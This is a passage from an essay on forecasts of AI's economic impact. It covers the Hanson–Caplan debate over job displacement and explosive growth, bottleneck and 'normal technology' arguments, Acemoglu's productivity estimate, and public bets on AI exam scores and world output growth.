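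Hanson's side can fairly reply that people could have defended every earlier warning of sudden job loss in the same way. When the jobs that Frey and Osborne thought were at risk in 2013 didn't disappear, their supporters could have said that companies were still reorganizing, that the averages hid the losses, and that a job lasts until its last task is automated. Goldman Sachs economists, quoted in Transformer, say that predictions of this kind have "a long history but a poor track record". If no employment figures could count against a prediction, nobody should treat the first bad month as proof of it.

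The reply works well against anyone who won't name a date, but Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, did. In spring 2025 he said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The one-year mark has passed, and unemployment is 4.0%. The 11% fall in exposed jobs for young workers took three and a half years, may not be mostly due to AI, and is still far less than half. His range runs until 2030, but the change would now have to be very fast to reach his figures.

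The reply shows that both sides should say in advance which figures would change their minds, but it doesn't show that AI is far off. An excuse that people used wrongly in 2013 can still be true in 2026, and the bookkeepers' jobs would be equally safe at the halfway point whether the second half took two years or a hundred.

### What would count against each side

Total unemployment is a poor choice, because a recession can raise it without AI and a shrinking labor force can keep it down. Comparisons between groups of workers or companies are better:

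| What to watch | Latest result | Would count against Hanson | Would count against people who expect replacement soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young workers in exposed jobs | 19% shortfall | The gap spreads to workers in their thirties and forties | The gap closes when hiring recovers |
| People leaving or losing exposed jobs | Fewer than in 2022 | Layoffs rise there while other jobs grow | Layoffs stay low as AI use deepens |
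| Companies that use AI, compared with others | No difference in Denmark up to 2024 | They cut staff while selling as much as before | Still no difference once AI does whole projects |
| Job features that predict automation | Little change since 1999 | Features of office work become the best predictors | The speed of equipment remains the best |

Someone who expects AI to replace most workers by the early 2030s should expect several of the changes in the third column by about 2028. If AI companies' sales keep multiplying until then and none of these changes has appeared, slow reorganization will be a much less convincing explanation for their absence than it is now.

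If the gap spreads, Hanson should take it seriously well before machines do most jobs. If experienced workers in jobs exposed to AI started losing work and pay while the rest of the economy grew, that would not fit the pattern he has relied on since 2019.

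## Why capable AI might still change the economy slowly

Hanson and Caplan both doubt that AI will replace most workers soon, but they disagree about what would happen if it could. Hanson thinks the world economy might then double every few months. Caplan expects hundreds of obstacles to keep growth much slower than that, however capable the AI is.

### Why Hanson expects an explosion

Hanson told Return that a factory produces goods worth its own cost within months but can't make the people it needs. He explains the economics in *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. Extra machines add little without extra people to work with them. Textbooks often assume that a third of income goes to the owners of capital, meaning machines and buildings, and two thirds to workers. On that assumption, doubling capital alone raises output by only about 26%, so today's economy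 has to grow mostly through innovation. If factories could also make substitutes for almost all workers, doubling capital would double output. Economists call this an AK model, after its equation *Y* = *AK*, in which *Y* is output, *K* is capital and *A* is the output from each unit of capital.

The speed of growth then depends on how much people reinvest. If capital produces its own value every three months and its owners reinvest all of that output, the economy doubles every three months. If they reinvest a quarter, roughly the share of output the world invests now, capital grows by 25% every three months and doubles in about nine months.

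Hanson has also estimated the speed from history. In a 2008 article quoted by Econlib (2008), he wrote that a transition like the last two would make growth 60 to 250 times as fast, so the economy would double in a week to a month. But dividing a fifteen-year doubling time by 60 to 250 gives a range of three weeks to three months, which is closer to the "every few months" he has used since.

One factory's payback time is probably too optimistic a guide to growth, because the mines and power stations that supply it take longer to build. Input-output tables account for these suppliers by recording what each industry buys from the others. Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* describes an estimate, based on such tables, that the economy would double roughly once a year if labor were free, even under heavy regulation. That is slower than Hanson's figure but more than twenty times as fast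 as the world economy grows now. Hanson accepts that energy or raw materials might eventually limit growth, but he thinks an AI economy could grow a lot before then.

He also assumes an "open" economy, which leaves out much of what Caplan is worried about.

### Caplan's bottlenecks

In *Explosive Growth Bet*, a post on his blog Bet On It, Caplan explained why he was betting Barnett that world output would not grow by more than 30% in any year before 2043. He thinks Barnett is under a focusing illusion, the tendency to overrate the importance of whatever you are thinking about. Even technologies that look great, he argues, run into bottlenecks in resources, distribution, other technology and, above all, politics. Caplan asks how output could more than double in a year when it takes a decade to collect the right building permits. He expects small restrictions, like those that held back nuclear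 power, to accumulate and slow AI even without a ban.

He also considers an AI so persuasive that regulators would approve whatever it wanted. He calls this an absurd fantasy, because there is a limit to how persuasive any being can be, and the regulators could ask an AI how to resist.

Caplan's question about permits makes Barnett's side of the bet look harder to win than it is, because the bet requires growth of 30% rather than a doubling. Delay also matters less than he suggests. Suppose every new factory opened ten years after the investment, with capital otherwise as productive as in the example above and a quarter of output reinvested. The growth rate *g* then satisfies *g* = *e*^(−10*g*), which gives growth of about 19% a year. Caplan would win his bet, but the world economy would still double every four years. To keep growth anywhere near normal, regulators would have to refuse most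 projects or strictly limit their number, not just approve them slowly.

### How a slow step limits a fast one

Caplan's view has more support in economics than his list of obstacles suggests. Suppose an engineer takes 40 hours to inspect a bridge, 20 of them on site and 20 writing the report. If AI makes the writing ten times as fast, the whole job takes 22 hours. If AI makes the writing instant, the job still takes 20 hours, only two fewer. Extending AI to the site visit would help much more. If AI did 90% of the whole job instantly, the engineer would need 4 hours, and if it did 99%, 24 minutes.

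In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) model the US economy as a set of "weak links" like the site visit. Every task is essential, so total output stays finite even with an infinite amount of some tasks. They find that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs, and that most growth has come from moving tasks from people to machines. If businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, private-sector productivity would have grown 87% less by 2023.

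In Jones and Tonetti's simulation, economic growth rises to only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where automation has been unusually fast, growth explodes around 2060, but only once machines have taken over the last weak links. Jones and Tonetti call the numbers preliminary. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to find out which tasks businesses had automated in each year, and they describe this measurement as "heroic".

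The dates also depend heavily on how fast automation goes. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), written after a talk by Jones, notes that annual growth reaches 13% by 2040 in Jones's fastest scenario, a rate that would double the economy in under six years. The blogger expects automation to come sooner, and therefore growth of at least 30% by 2040.

The danger from AI could rise quickly even if output rises slowly. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that someone who wants to do harm has to break only one link in a chain. AI that is superhuman at software engineering might do little for growth by itself, but a criminal could use it to hack the financial system.

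### Acemoglu's estimate

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Acemoglu estimated how much AI would raise productivity over ten years. His estimate became the best-known calculation on the skeptical side. He multiplied the share of the economy that AI would affect by the average saving in cost:

- AI could do or help with about 19.9% of tasks, weighted by their economic importance.
- It would be profitable to use AI for about 23% of those within ten years, which makes 4.6% of the economy.
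- AI would save about 27% of the labor cost of these tasks. Labor is a little over half of their total cost, so the total falls by about 14.4%.
- 4.6% of 14.4% is 0.66%.

The economy would therefore produce 0.66% more from the same labor and capital after ten years, or less than 0.07% more each year.

The 23% figure looks like the weakest input because it comes from a study of computer vision, not language models, but correcting it wouldn't change the conclusion much. If companies used AI for every task in the original 19.9%, the gain would be 2.9%, still under 0.3% a year. A much larger gain requires AI to affect far more of the economy or to save far more on each task. According to Jones and Tonetti, Aghion and Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and arrived at about 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times his figure.

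*Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects, more fundamentally, that he left out AI's effect on research. Faster research can keep raising productivity year after year, while cheaper bookkeeping is a one-time gain. The essay suggests that even a fairly mild change in how scientists work could double productivity growth. Acemoglu's method suits AI that does some existing tasks a bit more cheaply, so we can't use it to rule out AI that speeds up invention.

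By July 2026, Acemoglu expected more from AI. Guggenheim (2026) reports in *AI's Economic Reckoning* that the past year's acceleration had surprised Acemoglu, especially in models that act as agents and are much better at coding and other simple cognitive tasks. He said that AI could "definitely" do 10% of tasks or jobs within ten years and that the disruption would be huge. He still thought it unrealistic that AI would do 40% or 50% of all entry-level jobs within a couple of years, which is a stronger claim than Amodei made. Acemoglu had also just signed a statement, with more than 200 economists and AI researchers, that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in far less time.

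He doesn't seem to have redone the calculation. If we replace his 4.6% with 10% and keep the same savings, the gain is still only 1.4% over ten years. Large job losses can come with small productivity gains, because a company that replaces a worker with a machine costing nearly as much saves very little.

### AI as normal technology

The fullest recent case for slow change is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton. They call AI "normal" but still consider it important, comparing it to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform the economy over decades, even if its abilities improve quickly.

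They divide the process into four stages, as Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* explains: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people use the products, and organizations, laws and habits change to fit. The later stages hold back the earlier ones, because developers often learn what is wrong with a product only when people use it. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, became better than any human after three hours of training. Self-driving cars have taken more than two decades, because they have to learn on real roads. A tool for predicting sepsis did well in its maker's tests, then missed two thirds of the cases in actual hospitals.

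Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, uses the electrification of factories to show that companies may have to reorganize before they benefit from a new technology. According to Axios' *There is no productivity crisis, experts say* (2018), at least half of American factories still had no electricity in 1919, three decades after the first working AC motor. But factory owners had to buy motors and often rebuild their factories, while most offices already have everything they need to run a chatbot.

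Narayanan and Kapoor accept that companies can now put a new AI model in front of hundreds of millions of people at once, but they say making a model available isn't the same as diffusion. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The share is probably higher now, because AI companies' sales have risen so much since then. In a follow-up on their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they add that almost a year after ChatGPT got "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day.

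That example also shows how quickly a bottleneck can disappear. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it made ChatGPT choose the right kind of model automatically, and the use of thinking models rose sharply without people having to learn new habits or reorganize anything.

Other obstacles are harder to remove by improving the software. American air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades, and Narayanan says the reason doesn't seem to be that radiologists still beat AI at some particular skill.

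Narayanan and Kapoor's central claim is that many limits on AI's power are outside the AI system, so it can't overcome them by improving its own design. They admit in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI does learn to improve itself. This concession is sensible, but it weakens their claim, because if the important limits were all external, self-improvement shouldn't make much difference to whether they are right.

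### How many AI workers, and how fast

Barnett's argument, which Caplan quotes in his post, starts, like Hanson's, from the slow growth of the human workforce. The number of AI workers could grow very fast because companies can make chips quickly and copy software cheaply, and those workers could do research that improves later AI. Barnett agrees that physical bottlenecks would eventually stop growth from accelerating, but perhaps only after it had reached a rate that would seem extreme today.

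In June 2023 the magazine Asterisk published *The Great Inflection?*, a debate between the economist Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu, then associate director of Epoch AI, about whether AI that can do most or all of what people do would cause explosive growth. They defined "explosive" as at least ten times the past century's growth rate, or about 20% a year, for at least a decade. Besiroglu put the probability at 65%, and Clancy put it at 10% to 20%.

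Clancy explained why a century of automation had left growth steady at about 2%. Suppose machines take over 1% of the tasks in research every year. The people who used to do them move to the remaining tasks, which now have 1% more workers. But new ideas also get harder to find, so each task needs 1% more hours. The two effects cancel out, so growth stays the same. Growth explodes only if machines take over tasks much faster than that, or take over all of them.

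Besiroglu expected AI to change the economy much faster. Earlier machines each automated a small piece of production and needed expensive changes around them, while an AI that can do whatever a person can might take over many tasks at once. He also said that output could rise tenfold or a hundredfold even if AI could not do a quarter of all tasks.

We can check this with a formula from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) for the most research an economy could do with unlimited computing. The same reasoning applies to output in general. If machines do a share α of all tasks and the people they replace move to the remaining tasks, output can rise by a factor of at most (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ)). The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. It is 0 if the economy needs tasks in fixed proportions, as in the bridge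 example.

| Share of tasks machines do | Most that output can rise if σ = 0 | Most that output can rise if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 16 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

Besiroglu's tenfold rise in output is possible with a quarter of tasks left to people, but only if tasks can replace each other to some extent. A decade of 20% growth would multiply output by about 6.2. For that to happen, machines would have to take over at least 84% of tasks within the decade if σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0, or 60% if it is 0.5. These calculations use the upper limit on output gains for each level of automation, and they assume that a redundant accountant can become, say, a nurse.

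The table also shows that a permanent bottleneck doesn't have to mean slow growth. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes human checking as the ultimate weak link, which would prevent a singularity, or runaway growth, even if AI did 99% of the execution. That may be true, but output could still rise a hundredfold before the remaining 1% limited it.

### Whether AI can remove the bottlenecks too

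Clancy replied to Besiroglu that "a billion little bottlenecks" would slow the automation itself. Crops take time to grow and diseases take time to progress. A robot may have to learn a trade as slowly as an apprentice does, because nobody has written down what the job involves. New drugs need trials, and many professions need licenses. Clancy doubted that any one of these would prevent explosive growth, but thought that together they might. Industries with no bottlenecks could improve enormously, but their products would become cheap, so those industries would make up less and less of the economy.

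Besiroglu thought AI could work on many of the bottlenecks directly. Engineers could launch dozens of rocket designs at about the same time, instead of launching one, watching it explode and designing the next. AI could also plan better experiments and replace some of them with simulations. A scarce material would limit growth only if it was vital and had no substitute, and if nobody could greatly increase its supply. High prices would attract investors to any remaining bottleneck. Clancy answered that investors had always had this incentive, yet growth hadn't sped up.

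Extra minds can help only so much at once. The economist Phil Trammell told Epoch AI that there is a limit to how much engineers can improve an assembly line in five minutes, however many you send. But he added that a newly noticed bottleneck can also be a reason to expect faster growth, if AI will relieve it. For example, large research projects have always suffered because people share what they know slowly. A single, much bigger AI might not have to divide the work the same way.

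Technical bottlenecks therefore seem a weak basis for Caplan's confidence. If AI can do nearly all research, it can also study how to remove those bottlenecks, and the waiting times that remain would slow growth but not necessarily hold it to ordinary rates. Political obstacles seem a stronger basis, because more intelligence doesn't produce a building permit. Caplan is probably right that no AI will simply persuade regulators to give way.

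But governments might relent for other reasons. Besiroglu expected the possible gains to give them a powerful incentive to remove or avoid restrictions, and one of Caplan's readers commented that countries that kept restrictions could be outcompeted. A few countries could be enough to change the world total. Suppose countries producing a fifth of world output allow unrestricted building and double their output every year, while the rest don't grow at all. World output rises by 20% in the first year and 33% in the second, which is enough for Barnett to win. Caplan therefore needs nearly every large economy to hold back, including those that fear falling behind a rival. Hanson needs only a few open economies, along with AI that is cheap and capable enough to do almost all of the work, including physically building more factories.

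## Caplan's bet that AI would fail his exams

Caplan remains confident that the economy will change slowly, even though one of his forecasts about AI has already proved badly wrong. In early January 2023, he tested a claim by Alex Tabarrok, another George Mason economist, that AI could already beat most of their students. He gave ChatGPT the midterm from his fall 2022 labor economics course. He expected it to earn a C-, the grade he gives students who repeat slogans without much understanding. It scored 31 out of 100, as Caplan reported in *ChatGPT Takes My Midterm and Gets a D*.

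Caplan thought the D showed that Tabarrok was wrong, and it strengthened his suspicion that AI enthusiasts pick out the best output to show people. His reaction surprised Matthew Barnett. Barnett recalls in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* that ten years earlier, programs usually couldn't give even a coherent answer to an economics question, so a D was amazing progress. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson compared ChatGPT to a chess-playing horse that people call unimpressive because it wins only three games in ten. Caplan granted that a D was impressive in some sense, but said he couldn't get excited about it. Barnett then challenged him to a bet.

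### The terms

By January 30, 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI that Barnett chooses. The AI gets one attempt at each, and Caplan grades it as if it were one of his students. If it earns an A or A- on at least five of the six, he owes Barnett $500. Otherwise Barnett owes him $500. Barnett paid his stake in January 2023, and the two agreed that the terms already made up for expected inflation.

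Caplan grades the exams himself and knows which answers come from the AI, which is an obvious weakness. If Barnett thinks an exam was flawed or the grading unfair, he can appeal to Tabarrok, or to another economist they both accept. The judge can't change a grade, but can throw out the exam and replace it with the next most recent one. If the judge throws out more than four exams, the bet is cancelled and Barnett gets his money back.

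Getting As on at least five out of six exams is a demanding standard. If an AI has an even chance of an A on each exam, and the results are independent, its chance of meeting that standard is only 7 in 64, or about 11%. An AI with a 90% chance on each exam would succeed about 89% of the time. So Caplan could have accepted that AI would get As half the time by 2029 and still have thought the bet was a very good one for him.

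### From a D to an A

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Barnett gave it the same labor economics midterm, tried to copy Caplan's strict grading, and awarded it 66, above the 60 needed for an A. Collin Gray, a reader of Caplan's blog, ran the test separately, and Caplan gave that run 73 in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*. This would have been the fourth-highest score in the class.

| Question (maximum points) | ChatGPT, graded by Caplan | GPT-4, graded by Caplan | GPT-4, Barnett's run and grades |
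|---|---|---|---|
| Blackouts and the demand for labor (10) | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| What Krugman says about job losses (10) | 2 | 10 | 7 |
| Licensing car mechanics (10) | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| What Landsburg says about immigration (10) | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Credit markets and staying in school (10) | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| IQ and the return to college (10) | 3 | 8 | 10 |
| Inflation and the minimum wage (20) | 6 | 17 | 8 |
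| Immigration and productivity (20) | 7 | 15 | 9 |
| Total (100) | 31 | 73 | 66 |

GPT-4 improved on ChatGPT most in the question about what happens to low-skilled workers if prices keep rising and the government leaves the minimum wage unchanged. ChatGPT wrote that employers would want fewer of them, which is backwards, because inflation makes a fixed minimum wage cheaper to pay. GPT-4 wrote that employment might rise, and lost points mainly for confusing a change in demand with a change in the quantity demanded.

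Both models failed the question about mechanics. The question was whether mechanics' wages would definitely rise if the government started licensing them but the quality of their work didn't improve. Caplan's answer is yes, because licensing reduces the supply of mechanics while demand stays the same. GPT-4 answered that licensing could restrict supply but that higher wages weren't guaranteed. One of Barnett's readers thought this answer was defensible, since a license that everyone can easily get might not reduce supply at all.

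Neither man graded blind, but the grades don't look biased by self-interest. Caplan, who stood to lose money, gave GPT-4 the higher total. GPT-4's answers also varied from run to run. It got the question about credit markets wrong for Gray and right for Barnett, which matters because the bet allowed only one attempt. Barnett wasn't yet sure that GPT-4 was good enough to win.

Caplan was less cautious. He wrote that he wouldn't have been surprised by a C in 2023, a B in 2026, and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. "Base rates have clearly failed me," he admitted, referring to his rule that at least 95% of new technologies grossly underdeliver. But he didn't concede the bet. He gave himself a 10–15% chance of winning through luck, and noted that inflation was eroding the value of what he would have to repay.

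### Had GPT-4 seen the answers?

Caplan had published the midterm and his model answers in January, so he first suspected that they were in GPT-4's training data and that it might just be repeating his answers. Several knowledgeable friends assured him that GPT-4 had no new training data, but he had a better way to check, because he was teaching a new course on economics and public policy for which no earlier exams existed.

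GPT-4 scored 74 out of 90 on the new midterm, the highest score in the class. In *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan (2023) wrote, "This is the real deal," and compared himself to doubting Thomas, the apostle who wouldn't believe in the resurrection until he had touched the wounds.

In one question, a pandemic will destroy a million life-years if the government does nothing and 200,000 if it acts, but acting lowers everyone's quality of life by 1% for a year. The task was to find the population above which acting does more harm than good. Acting saves 800,000 life-years and takes the equivalent of 0.01 life-years from each person, so the answer is 80 million. GPT-4 worked this out and got full marks.

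GPT-4's worst answer, which earned 10 points out of 15, was about whether effective altruists should fund a universal basic income. Caplan took off points partly because GPT-4 hadn't said that the purpose of an experiment would be to convince supporters that the policy is misguided. A reader complained that this penalized GPT-4 for disagreeing with Caplan's politics.

The new exam makes leaked answers a very poor explanation for GPT-4's performance, though the model may still have benefited from its large training set. One question on the new exam was about an essay Caplan had already published. On the old midterm, 12 of the 42 points that GPT-4 gained over ChatGPT came from the two questions about what Krugman and Landsburg say, where a model trained on much of the internet has an advantage. But if we replace those two perfect scores with its average on the other four true-or-false questions,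 its total is still 63.5, a narrow A.

How well AI did also depended on whose test it took. In *ChatGPT has Aced the Test of Understanding in College Economics*, Geerling, Mateer and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT a standard test of introductory economics. It ranked in the 91st percentile in microeconomics and the 99th in macroeconomics, compared with American students who had just finished an introductory course. So Tabarrok's claim was more reasonable than it seemed from the D. Yet the day after Caplan posted his second A, *ChatGPT fails economics* (2023) described a very different result on another economist's exam. Its readers wondered whether the test had used GPT-4 or the weaker free version.

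In April 2023 Caplan told a reporter that he would probably lose and was "just hoping to get lucky", according to The Guardian's *This economist won every bet he made on the future* (2023). He doesn't appear to have conceded or paid since. The median forecast on Metaculus' *When will Bryan Caplan first announce that he lost a bet?* (2020), which covers all his bets, was at one point January 2025. Under the terms, he has until January 2029 to hold the test, but AI has improved so much since GPT-4 that Barnett would very probably win if they held it now.

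### Barnett's own losing bet

Less than a year before he challenged Caplan, Barnett had been betting against rapid progress. In April 2022 someone on the forum LessWrong had put a chance of more than 30% on AI becoming extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, thought this was much too high. They offered to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one of these seven things would happen by a deadline:

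- AI scores above 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of academic and professional knowledge.
- AI scores above 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator.
- AI solves more than 80% of the competition-level programming problems in a benchmark called APPS.
- AI wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.
- A lab trains one model with more than 10^30 calculations, or with computing worth $1 billion.
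- A robot reliably washes dishes and puts them away, about as fast as a person.
- Tesla's self-driving software makes less than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

Tomás B. took the bet for the start of 2026, with each side staking $500. Nathan Helm-Burger took the bet for the start of 2030 and staked $1,500 against Barnett's $500, so he would profit on average only if the chance that at least two of the seven happened was above 75%. Barnett thought he would probably lose to Helm-Burger, but at those stakes he needed only a better than 25% chance of winning.

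Within months of the bet, a new model did surprisingly well on MATH. Barnett downloaded the problems and found that many were simple enough for ordinary math software. By early November 2022, before ChatGPT's release, he expected to lose. He conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after GPT-4's release, and Besiroglu conceded that December. Both paid early. By 2025 AI had met all four conditions about tests, but not the ones about the robot and the self-driving Tesla.

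Barnett was "quite shocked" by how poor his reasoning had been. Random guessing scores 25% on MMLU, and scores were rising quickly. The computing used in training had been doubling every six months, a pace that would easily have met the bet's condition on computing if it continued. In a comment quoted on *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, a prediction market about the bet, he added that his timelines had been too long.

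Barnett has since changed sides, and *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* describes him arguing for short timelines against his colleague Ege Erdil. Barnett expected US economic growth to pass 5% a year in about 10 to 15 years, while Erdil expected it to take 30 to 35 years or more.

But when Barnett took the bets in 2022, he wrote that there was a "huge gap" between AI getting high test scores and AI changing the economy. After he lost, he gave separate dates for each. Over two years, his median date for AI that scores very highly on college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025, and his date for AI that radically transforms human life from about 2070 to 2047. He still allowed for long delays from regulation or war.

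### What losing would refute

Caplan's forecast about exams was wrong, whatever happens in 2029. He expected AI to be getting a mixture of As and Bs by then, but it got two As within three months of its first D.

Caplan's general habit of betting against dramatic predictions is easier to defend. By his own count, he had won all 23 of his settled bets by April 2023. Someone who is right 95% of the time still has a 71% chance of losing at least one bet out of 24, so one loss is not surprising. His mistake was using the record of overhyped technologies to predict a test score, because a technology's scores can rise every year even if it disappoints investors. Results on earlier AI tests were a better guide, and they suggested rapid improvement. Barnett had already learned this at his own expense when he bet Caplan.

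The belief that the economy will change slowly is much harder to test with an exam. Caplan told The Guardian that he now expected larger economic effects, and sooner. But he had expected very little, so the effects "could be 10 times as big as I thought" without being huge. He pointed out that the first telephones appeared in the 1870s and that reliable calls to Europe took about another 80 years. He later made a bet with Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, he still expected AI to take decades to have its full effect, as electricity and the internet did.

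This is consistent. Suppose he had thought there was a 20% chance that AI would soon do well on his exams, and a 10% chance that, if it did, it would transform the economy within twenty years. If transformation required the exam skills, its overall chance was 2%. Once AI had passed, the chance would be 10%, five times as high but still low. It would stay low because he thinks people adopt new technology slowly, and GPT-4's grades are almost no evidence of how quickly they will adopt it.

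One of Caplan's readers had objected from the start that passing exams isn't an economically useful task "except to students who want to cheat", and would have preferred to bet on something companies pay for, such as marketing copy. Another reader joked that studies show little overlap between what AIs do in school and the skills they need on the job. The joke referred to Caplan's book *The Case Against Education*, which argues that employers value degrees mostly as a sign of what kind of person the graduate is, and much less for what the graduate learned.

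On Caplan's own theory, an A should mean less for an AI than for a student. A student who gets one is probably also hardworking and able to learn a job. We can't assume that about an AI, because it could do well on exams without having those other traits.

Exam skills can still be part of a real job, especially for economists. Jason Furman ran the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, with a staff of about 35. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) estimates that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the council did then. If he had to choose between 20 staff economists and current AI systems, he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly" take the AI. Many of his friends and former colleagues disagreed. His estimate is based on his knowledge of the work, not on an office that had made the switch, and he treats what the council should do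 in future as a separate question. But the government pays for this kind of research and advice, so it is much closer than a midterm to what Caplan's reader wanted to bet on.

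## Bets on growth, wages and computer spending

Caplan's reader wanted a bet on something companies pay for instead of on exam grades. Hanson had offered similar bets in 2014, and Caplan, Moll and others have made more since. The bets use official statistics such as output and wages, so nobody has to grade an AI's work. But the bettors still have to find a statistic that would change a lot if one view of AI were right and hardly at all if it were wrong.

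### Hanson's offers of 2014

In late 2014 many people were predicting that automation would soon destroy far more jobs than before, and Elon Musk was warning of serious danger from AI within ten years. Hanson (2014), in *AI Boom Bet Offers*, looked for a statistic that would have to rise if the job predictions were right. He reasoned that if software could take over many more jobs, companies would buy much more of it, along with computers to run it, so hardware should take up a growing share of the US economy.

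The share had shrunk from 2.3% in 1997 to 1.56% in 2012. Hanson offered 20-to-1 odds that it wouldn't rise above 5% by 2025. Someone on Twitter accepted for $50, and another doubter offered 30 to 1.

Hanson also bet on labor's share of income, the part that goes to workers rather than to owners of businesses and property. It had fallen from 64% to 58% over the previous decade. He staked $1,200 against $100 from Chris Hallquist that it wouldn't fall below 40% by 2025. That would have required a drop of about 1.6 percentage points a year, nearly three times the earlier rate.

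His last two offers were about college majors. He gave 8 to 1 odds against computer science and engineering making up more than 15% of US college majors by 2025, compared with 7.9% in 2010. He gave 10 to 1 odds against there being more than 200,000 computer science majors, compared with 43,000 in 2010.

On January 1, 2025, Hanson added a note that he had won, but that Hallquist was "nowhere to be found". None of the four conditions had come true. Workers still received more than half of US income. Manufacturing makes up only about a tenth of the American economy, so computers and electronics would have had to grow to half of manufacturing to reach 5% of the economy. American colleges awarded a little over 100,000 computer science degrees in 2022, more than twice as many as in 2010 but only about half of Hanson's threshold.

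These bets could hardly have caught the AI boom that did come. They ended two years after ChatGPT's release, before most of the spending on AI chips. The bets on degrees had an even longer delay built in, because a student who chose computer science in 2023 on account of ChatGPT would usually graduate in 2027. (AI that writes code might also put students off the subject, so even the direction of the effect is unclear.)

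Another problem with the hardware bet is that Hanson's figures seem to measure what the American computer industry produces, not what American companies spend on computers. If so, a chip made in Taiwan for a data center in Texas adds little to them. A measure of spending would have come closer, but would probably still have fallen short. In February 2026 Evans (2026), a technology analyst, put the spending announced by the four big platform companies at $650 billion, about 2% of the US economy. Even if all of that went on hardware and came on top of the old 1.56%, the total would be under 4%.

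Labor's share of income also responds slowly to AI. If machines took over a fifth of all work, measured by pay, and their owners kept all the money, labor's share would fall from 58% to about 46%, and Hanson would still have won the bet. If it had fallen below 40%, he could reasonably have blamed something else, since he thought that automation wasn't the main cause of the share's existing decline and that the decline might continue anyway.

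Someone who offers 20-to-1 odds naturally sets a threshold very far from the current level. Hanson's wins are evidence against the prediction that machines would take a large share of jobs by 2025, but very weak evidence about the language models that came out just before the deadline. He acknowledged in 2014 that world figures and software spending would have been better to bet on, but he had trouble finding those figures.

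### Caplan and Barnett on one year of 30% growth

Caplan's 2023 bet with Barnett uses a broader measure, real gross world product. Barnett wins if it is more than 30% above its previous yearly peak in any year before January 1, 2043. Because the comparison is with the peak, a recovery from a deep slump doesn't count as explosive growth.

If that happens, Caplan pays whatever $2,000 invested in the S&P 500 index of large American companies on July 27, 2023 is then worth. If it doesn't, Barnett pays the value of $500 invested the same way. Caplan explained on Bet On It that a fixed $2,000 would be a trivial sum in 2043 if Barnett were right. He subtitled his post "I really hope I lose!" The bet is off if either of them dies.

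Barnett had already made a similar bet with Ted Sanders, at twice the stakes. Barnett also wins that bet if world energy consumption rises more than 30% above its previous peak in a year. This would help him if AI built factories and data centers extremely fast but statisticians undercounted their output. The bet with Caplan has no energy condition, and its terms don't specify whose estimate of world output counts. The choice of estimate could decide the bet if growth is around 29%, but not if it is 4% or 80%.

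The bet tests Caplan's view that bottlenecks will hold growth down however good AI gets. But his question about building permits concerned output doubling in a single year, and at 30% growth a year, doubling takes more than two and a half years. Someone could therefore accept everything Caplan wrote about doubling and still expect him to lose the bet.

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, had already used Barnett's 30% threshold to define explosive growth, and asked whether it would happen by 2100. Davidson reports that output per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, which favors Caplan, but that the growth of world output has sped up enormously over the past 10,000 years, which favors Barnett. Barnett also needs the next acceleration to come within twenty years of the bet, so he could lose even if he is right that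 growth will accelerate.

### Four times as much or half as much by 2044

Karnofsky's bet with Caplan covers disaster as well as growth, because Karnofsky expects AI to change the world economy dramatically but hasn't decided whether the change will be for better or worse. He wins $5,000 if, in any year through 2044, real gross world product is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. They will adjust both amounts for inflation.

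World output would have to grow about 7.2% a year to quadruple between 2024 and 2044. At 3% a year, roughly the recent rate, it would grow to about 1.8 times its 2024 level. China grew faster than 7.2% a year for decades, but the world as a whole never has. Karnofsky believes he would have lost this bet over every previous twenty-year period in history.

The longer growth stays normal, the faster it has to be afterwards. If the world economy grows at 3% a year until 2034, it must then grow by about 11.5% a year for ten years. If it grows at 3% until 2039, it must grow by about 21% a year for the last five. Growth also means that a disaster would have to cut output by more to bring it down to half its 2024 level. After ten years at 3%, the cut would have to be 63%.

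Although both are bets on world output, Caplan could win one and lose the other:

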